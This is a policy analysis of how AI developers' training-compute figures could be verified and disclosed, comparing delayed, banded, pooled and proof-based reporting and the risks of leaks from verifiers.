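Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model in November 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. By early December 2026, Anthropic had announced at least six stronger models, about one every two months: Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and then Fable 5.2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models' time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

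The table estimates what a compute figure is still worth after different delays.

| Age of the figure | Newer Anthropic models | Growth in time horizon | Information about the current flagship (bits) | What remains of a threefold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | – | 2.0 | 3 times |
| 3 months | 1 or 2 | 1.8 times | 1.6 | 2.1 times |
| 6 months | 3 | 3.2 times | 1.0 | 1.5 times |
| 12 months | 6 | 10 times | 0.5 | nothing |

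The column in bits assumes a rival who can estimate the current flagship's compute to within 0.3 decades (a factor of two) and predict the developer's compute growth to within a factor of two a year. Projecting a year-old figure forward is therefore no better than the rival's own estimate, but combining the two still narrows the range a little. The last column assumes that the whole industry becomes four times more efficient each year, the rate Amodei gave when he discussed DeepSeek.

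A three-month delay hides little beyond the developer's immediate schedule, because a rival can still estimate the current flagship's scale almost as well as from a fresh figure. A six-month delay halves the figure's value to the rival and is longer than the usual gap between leading American companies. A twelve-month delay is at least as long as the lead that Amodei thinks American companies have over Chinese ones.

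Information about efficiency stays useful for longer than the table suggests if the rival is behind. A company nine months behind the developer can still change the budget for its own run if it reads the figure after six months, but after twelve it has probably trained its equivalent model already. A delay therefore protects this information only from rivals whose lag is shorter than the delay. An old figure is also useful to a state planning a secret run, which may have no deadline. The state wants to know how large a cluster it would have to hide, and the old figure remains a safe upper estimate because training methods keep improving.

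Nesov's reaction to McCandlish's statement supports this. Opus 4.6 was about ten months old by then, yet information about the Opus 4.x models still led Nesov to revise his forecast for 2027.

The delay in publishing a model's training compute should start at the model's release. If it started at the end of training, the figure might come out before the model, because Anthropic has held some finished models for months before releasing them. Models that a developer never releases would need a separate deadline, perhaps 18 months after training, or the public would never learn their compute.

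### Old and pooled data in competition law

Competition authorities have dealt with a similar problem for decades, when companies exchange sales or price figures through a trade association. In 1992 the European Commission prohibited an exchange of sales data among tractor makers in the United Kingdom, where four companies had about 80% of the market. It treated figures for individual companies as historic, and so mostly harmless, once they were more than a year old. In its 2011 guidelines, the Commission added that data could count as historic if its age was several times the average contract length in the industry. For AI, the nearest equivalent to contract length is probably the two months between releases, so compute figures would become historic after somewhere between six months and a year.

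Until 2023, American authorities also set a minimum size for pooled data in their guidance for health-care providers. An exchange of prices or wages was normally safe if a third party ran the survey, the data was more than three months old, and every published statistic combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%. A Justice Department official said the guidance was withdrawn partly because machine learning and pricing algorithms had made old data more valuable to competitors. AI developers presumably have such tools too.

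A pool of three or four AI developers would fail the American test. Suppose developers X, Y and Z used 2, 3.2 and 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP for their latest flagships, and the verifier publishes only the total, 6 × 10^26. X can subtract its own compute to learn that Y and Z used 4 × 10^26 together. If Z has announced that its models use less than 10^26, much as Anthropic did for most of its own, X can deduce that Y used between 3 and 4 × 10^26.

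Without that announcement, the pooled total would reveal less. If X starts with the same best guess for Y and Z, each uncertain by 0.3 orders of magnitude, a typical total reduces the uncertainty about each to roughly 0.21 orders of magnitude, a gain of half a bit of information. X would learn even less if the pool had a fourth member. But the protection disappears if one member's figure leaks, or if the total covers a quarter in which only one developer finished a run.

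A verifier that wants to show how fast compute is growing should therefore use a larger pool of developers and publish their average growth rate instead of their total compute. The largest developer can dominate a total, but every developer has equal weight in the average. In a pool of the 12 developers that Epoch AI had counted at or above 10^25 FLOP, each would have a weight of about 8%.

### Checking a run before it ends

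If the verifier first looked at a run after 90 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could already have used three times a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their compute shares every two weeks, but even that would be too slow to enforce the limit on a cluster of 500,000 H100s, which could use 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

The verifier needs notice before a large run starts and needs to know how the developer is using its other chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a rule requiring approval before training is enforceable only if no unverified compute is available to train something else.

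An agreement can meet both needs by separating what the verifier receives from what the public receives:

1. Before the run, the developer tells the verifier the planned total, the number and type of chips, and the start date.
2. During the run, it reports the running total at agreed points, such as 50% and 80% of the limit.
3. When the run ends, it gives the verifier the exact total and the method behind it. The verifier tells the other parties only whether the run complied.
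4. On a fixed date at least six months after release, the developer publishes a band.

Rivals still learn something under a system of compliance proofs, even if the verifier announces nothing about runs that complied. If it must announce every breach, they learn as much from its silence as from the label "below 10^26".

The developer can also show that it hasn't changed its figure in the meantime. When it files its final total, it publishes a digital fingerprint that software calculates from the total and a long random number. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the total, and the developer can't find a different total that fits. If it later reveals both numbers, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. Without the random number, a rival could find the total by trying every possible value, since there are only 90 per order of magnitude when the total is given to two significant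 figures. Software for this is already widely used.

### Leaks from the verifier

This arrangement moves the risk from the publication to the verifier, which would hold exact, current figures for every developer. A few evaluators are already in a similar position. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Those companies would also like to hire people with the skills for such work.

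Verifiers can depend on developers for money as well. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for with credits. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could include rules on such payments and on how soon a verifier's employee may join a developer.

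Government ties are harder to remove, because a treaty body usually recruits its staff from the member states. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence services had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A state with its own AI companies would be similarly tempted to use compute inspections to learn more than whether the other side had complied.

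A leak from the verifier would also be much more informative than an ordinary rumour. In the earlier example, a former employee's claim that Opus 4.x used less than 10^26 FLOP gave a doubtful rival less than 0.2 bits of information. Suppose an inspector made the same claim, and the rival thought the inspector would make it 95% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false. The rival's belief in the claim would rise from 6% to 75%, a gain of 2.3 bits.

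Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading the records at the developer's offices and taking away only their conclusion. The verifier could also keep each company's file from staff who come from a country with a competing developer. Baker and colleagues recommend vetting network taps and sensors extensively and strictly limiting what they can do. The surest protection is to keep the exact figure from the verifier, which is the aim of proofs of compliance.

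### Proving that a total is below a limit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a compute limit, the statement would be "C is no more than 10^26 FLOP". In one standard method, the developer picks a random number r and publishes a sealed version of its total:

P = g^C × h^r

Here g and h are fixed public values in a number system where nobody can feasibly work out the total C from its sealed value P, or find a second total that gives the same P. Multiplying two sealed values gives the sealed value of the sum of their totals, so the verifier can add totals without unsealing them.

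The developer then has to prove that the limit minus C isn't negative. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 100. If C is 70, the difference is 30, which in seven binary digits is 0011110. The developer seals each digit separately, then proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent 100 − C. If C were 130, the difference would be −30, which no seven binary digits can represent. The verifier never sees the digits, so it learns only that C is at most 100.

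This proof doesn't establish where C came from, so a developer that used 130 units could seal the number 70 and still produce a valid proof. Proving every step of the training itself could in principle prevent this. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) did so for an image model with 10 million parameters, and proving a single training step took about 15 minutes. A language model with 100 billion parameters is 10,000 times larger and may need hundreds of thousands of steps.

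Trusted hardware is a more practical source for C. Each chip would hold a secret key and use it to sign a record of its work. A program approved by both sides would add up the records inside a protected part of a processor and output only "yes" or "no". Baker and colleagues expect such on-chip features to eventually give the smallest margins of error, though developers may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. They also propose network taps, vetted by both sides, that compare the traffic between chips with the declared work. Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips.

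Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre could show compliance by elimination. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. For example, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million at 40% utilisation. Once the verifier has confirmed more than 146 million chip-hours of other work, fewer than 70 million remain. A cautious verifier would want to confirm more, because the same run needs only 56 million at 50% utilisation. This method doesn't reveal the exact compute used for the largest run, but it requires the verifier to learn a lot about the data centre's other work.

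Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast data can leave small groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection is fast enough to send text to customers but not to exchange the updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors could exclude those chips from the calculation without reading any code.

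### How ready the methods are

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the approaches they covered would need years of research. But they thought engineers could take less than two years to design and test one version of a sealed processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it. On 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concluded in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools still weren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to reopen.

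More than 100 researchers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). But Baker and colleagues list several things that still need building or testing, including small computing clusters that both sides trust and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. For the next few years, then, an agreement that lets inspectors learn less about a developer would probably also give them less assurance.

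### What inspectors learn from their instruments

An inspector who measures electricity use can estimate a training run's total compute even if the developer submits only a proof of compliance. For example, a run that used 69,000 megawatt-hours performed about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 40% utilisation. In a small experiment with two Nvidia V100 chips, estimates of training compute from power readings alone had a median error of about 13%, less than half the error the European Commission tolerates in declarations.

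Network traffic may reveal more than total training compute. When groups of chips train copies of the same model, they must exchange updates for all its parameters after each step, so the volume of traffic grows with the number of parameters. An inspector who saw the raw traffic and knew how the developer had divided the work could estimate N for a dense model, then use the power readings to calculate D.

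Instruments can keep this information private only if they process their readings internally and output just the result, which is what Baker and colleagues mean by confidential analysis. Until such devices exist, a proof hides the total from the public and other states, but not from an inspector with a power meter.

### Who sees what under current proposals

The main proposals and experiments of 2026 all give outside checkers much more than the public.

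| Scheme | What the checker works from | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's disclosures | A log of every job, with chip-hours and dates, plus code and datasets for research jobs | Shares of compute by activity, about every two weeks |
| Anthropic's measurements | Internal data, once the planned evaluators arrive | Shares of research compute for one week |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Training compute, staff interviews and results for unreleased models | Conclusions and the evidence Anthropic did not redact |

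Dean and Larsen propose that the company also publish its method, an estimate of the error rate, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that don't improve capabilities. They want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for false statements, such as the safety frameworks California requires, and later through financial reports. Lifland considers the verified records essential and public disclosure desirable but less necessary.

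The published shares would reveal little about any single model. At $2 an hour, Anthropic's quarterly compute spending, as estimated by You, would rent about 2.3 million H100s. A run on 100,000 H100s would use 4.4% of that, which is less than the roughly 6% that Dean and Larsen hope to get the error down to with strict auditing. Their main research category also combines training with experiments, so moving chips from one to the other wouldn't change the share.

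A rival would learn more about the company's research as a whole. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to research on capabilities, which for a company of Anthropic's size would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Outsiders can make the same conversion for other companies, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total capacity of five leading developers. The log itself is far more sensitive, because an auditor could use the chip-hours, chip types and dates of each job to calculate C for every run, and an auditor who also had the code and datasets wouldn't have to guess N or D.

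Anthropic's own figures, published on 17 September, are a modest example of delayed publication because they were already two months old. Between 13 and 20 July, safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute and research led by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. According to a summary on a Korean developer forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), an outside check would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions and the checker to rerun the classification on a random sample of jobs. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

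METR's assessment is the best example so far of restricted access. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. In return, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A compute verifier should have the same right, so that readers can give a conclusion less weight when they know important evidence is missing.

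A government could also have access to more than the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions in exchange for getting the report, but wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Under an international agreement, this access would add another group of people who could leak the figures.

### The case for publishing everything

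Anthropic has made some of the strongest arguments for openness, but it has also defended redactions. When it released its measurements, the company wrote that developers should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also described compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

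Full publication would make the public less dependent on a verifier that might be biased, underfunded or wrong. Independent researchers find mistakes when they can see data, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with Chinchilla's equation. One company's openness can also prompt another's. Kaplan released Anthropic's pretraining losses twelve days after OpenAI's were released and described this as "responding in kind". Dean and Larsen hope for a similar "race to the top" if companies can credibly show that they are slowing down. Secrecy also favours the largest companies, which can learn about their competitors by hiring their staff and paying analysts for estimates.

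The main objection to publishing an exact total is that the public still can't check it. Besiroglu and colleagues had hundreds of data points, but nobody can test a single compute figure without the logs behind it. Publication also isn't fully reciprocal, because the developer that trains most efficiently reveals the most, and states outside the agreement can read every figure without declaring anything.

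The objection to publishing exact compute figures is convincing for new models but gets weaker with time. Publishing the counting rules, the verifier's error estimate and any objections the verifier has would help the public judge the system, and rivals would learn almost nothing about a particular model. The exact figure could be published a year after release, when it would reveal little about current plans. A longer delay would be reasonable if the parties are more worried about states planning secret runs than about commercial rivals.

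### Five ways of reporting compared

The table assumes a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a rival whose estimate of the developer's compute is uncertain by 0.3 decades. The ranges in bits cover the three hypothetical developers used earlier to compare bands. Each row describes one form of reporting used alone, so under delayed publication the verifier also has to wait.

| Form of reporting | What a rival learns | Expected leak (bits) | What the verifier can check |
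|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, published at once | The total, and from it rough estimates of size, data and efficiency | 2.0 | Compliance, growth, and whether declared runs account for all the compute |
| Banded, with edges at 10^25 and 10^26 | The rough scale of the run and whether it complied | 0.6–0.9 | Compliance, but not growth within a band or modest amounts of missing compute |
| Exact, delayed by 12 months | Little about current plans, but still useful to rivals more than a year behind | 0.5 about the current flagship, 2.0 about the old model | Past compliance only, too late to stop a run |
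| Restricted to the verifier | Whether the run complied, if the verifier must announce breaches | 0.1–0.9, or 2.0 if the figure leaks | The same as with exact publication, and during the run if reports are prompt |
| Proof only | Whether the run complied | 0.1–0.9 | Compliance, once the methods work, but not growth or how close the run came to the limit |
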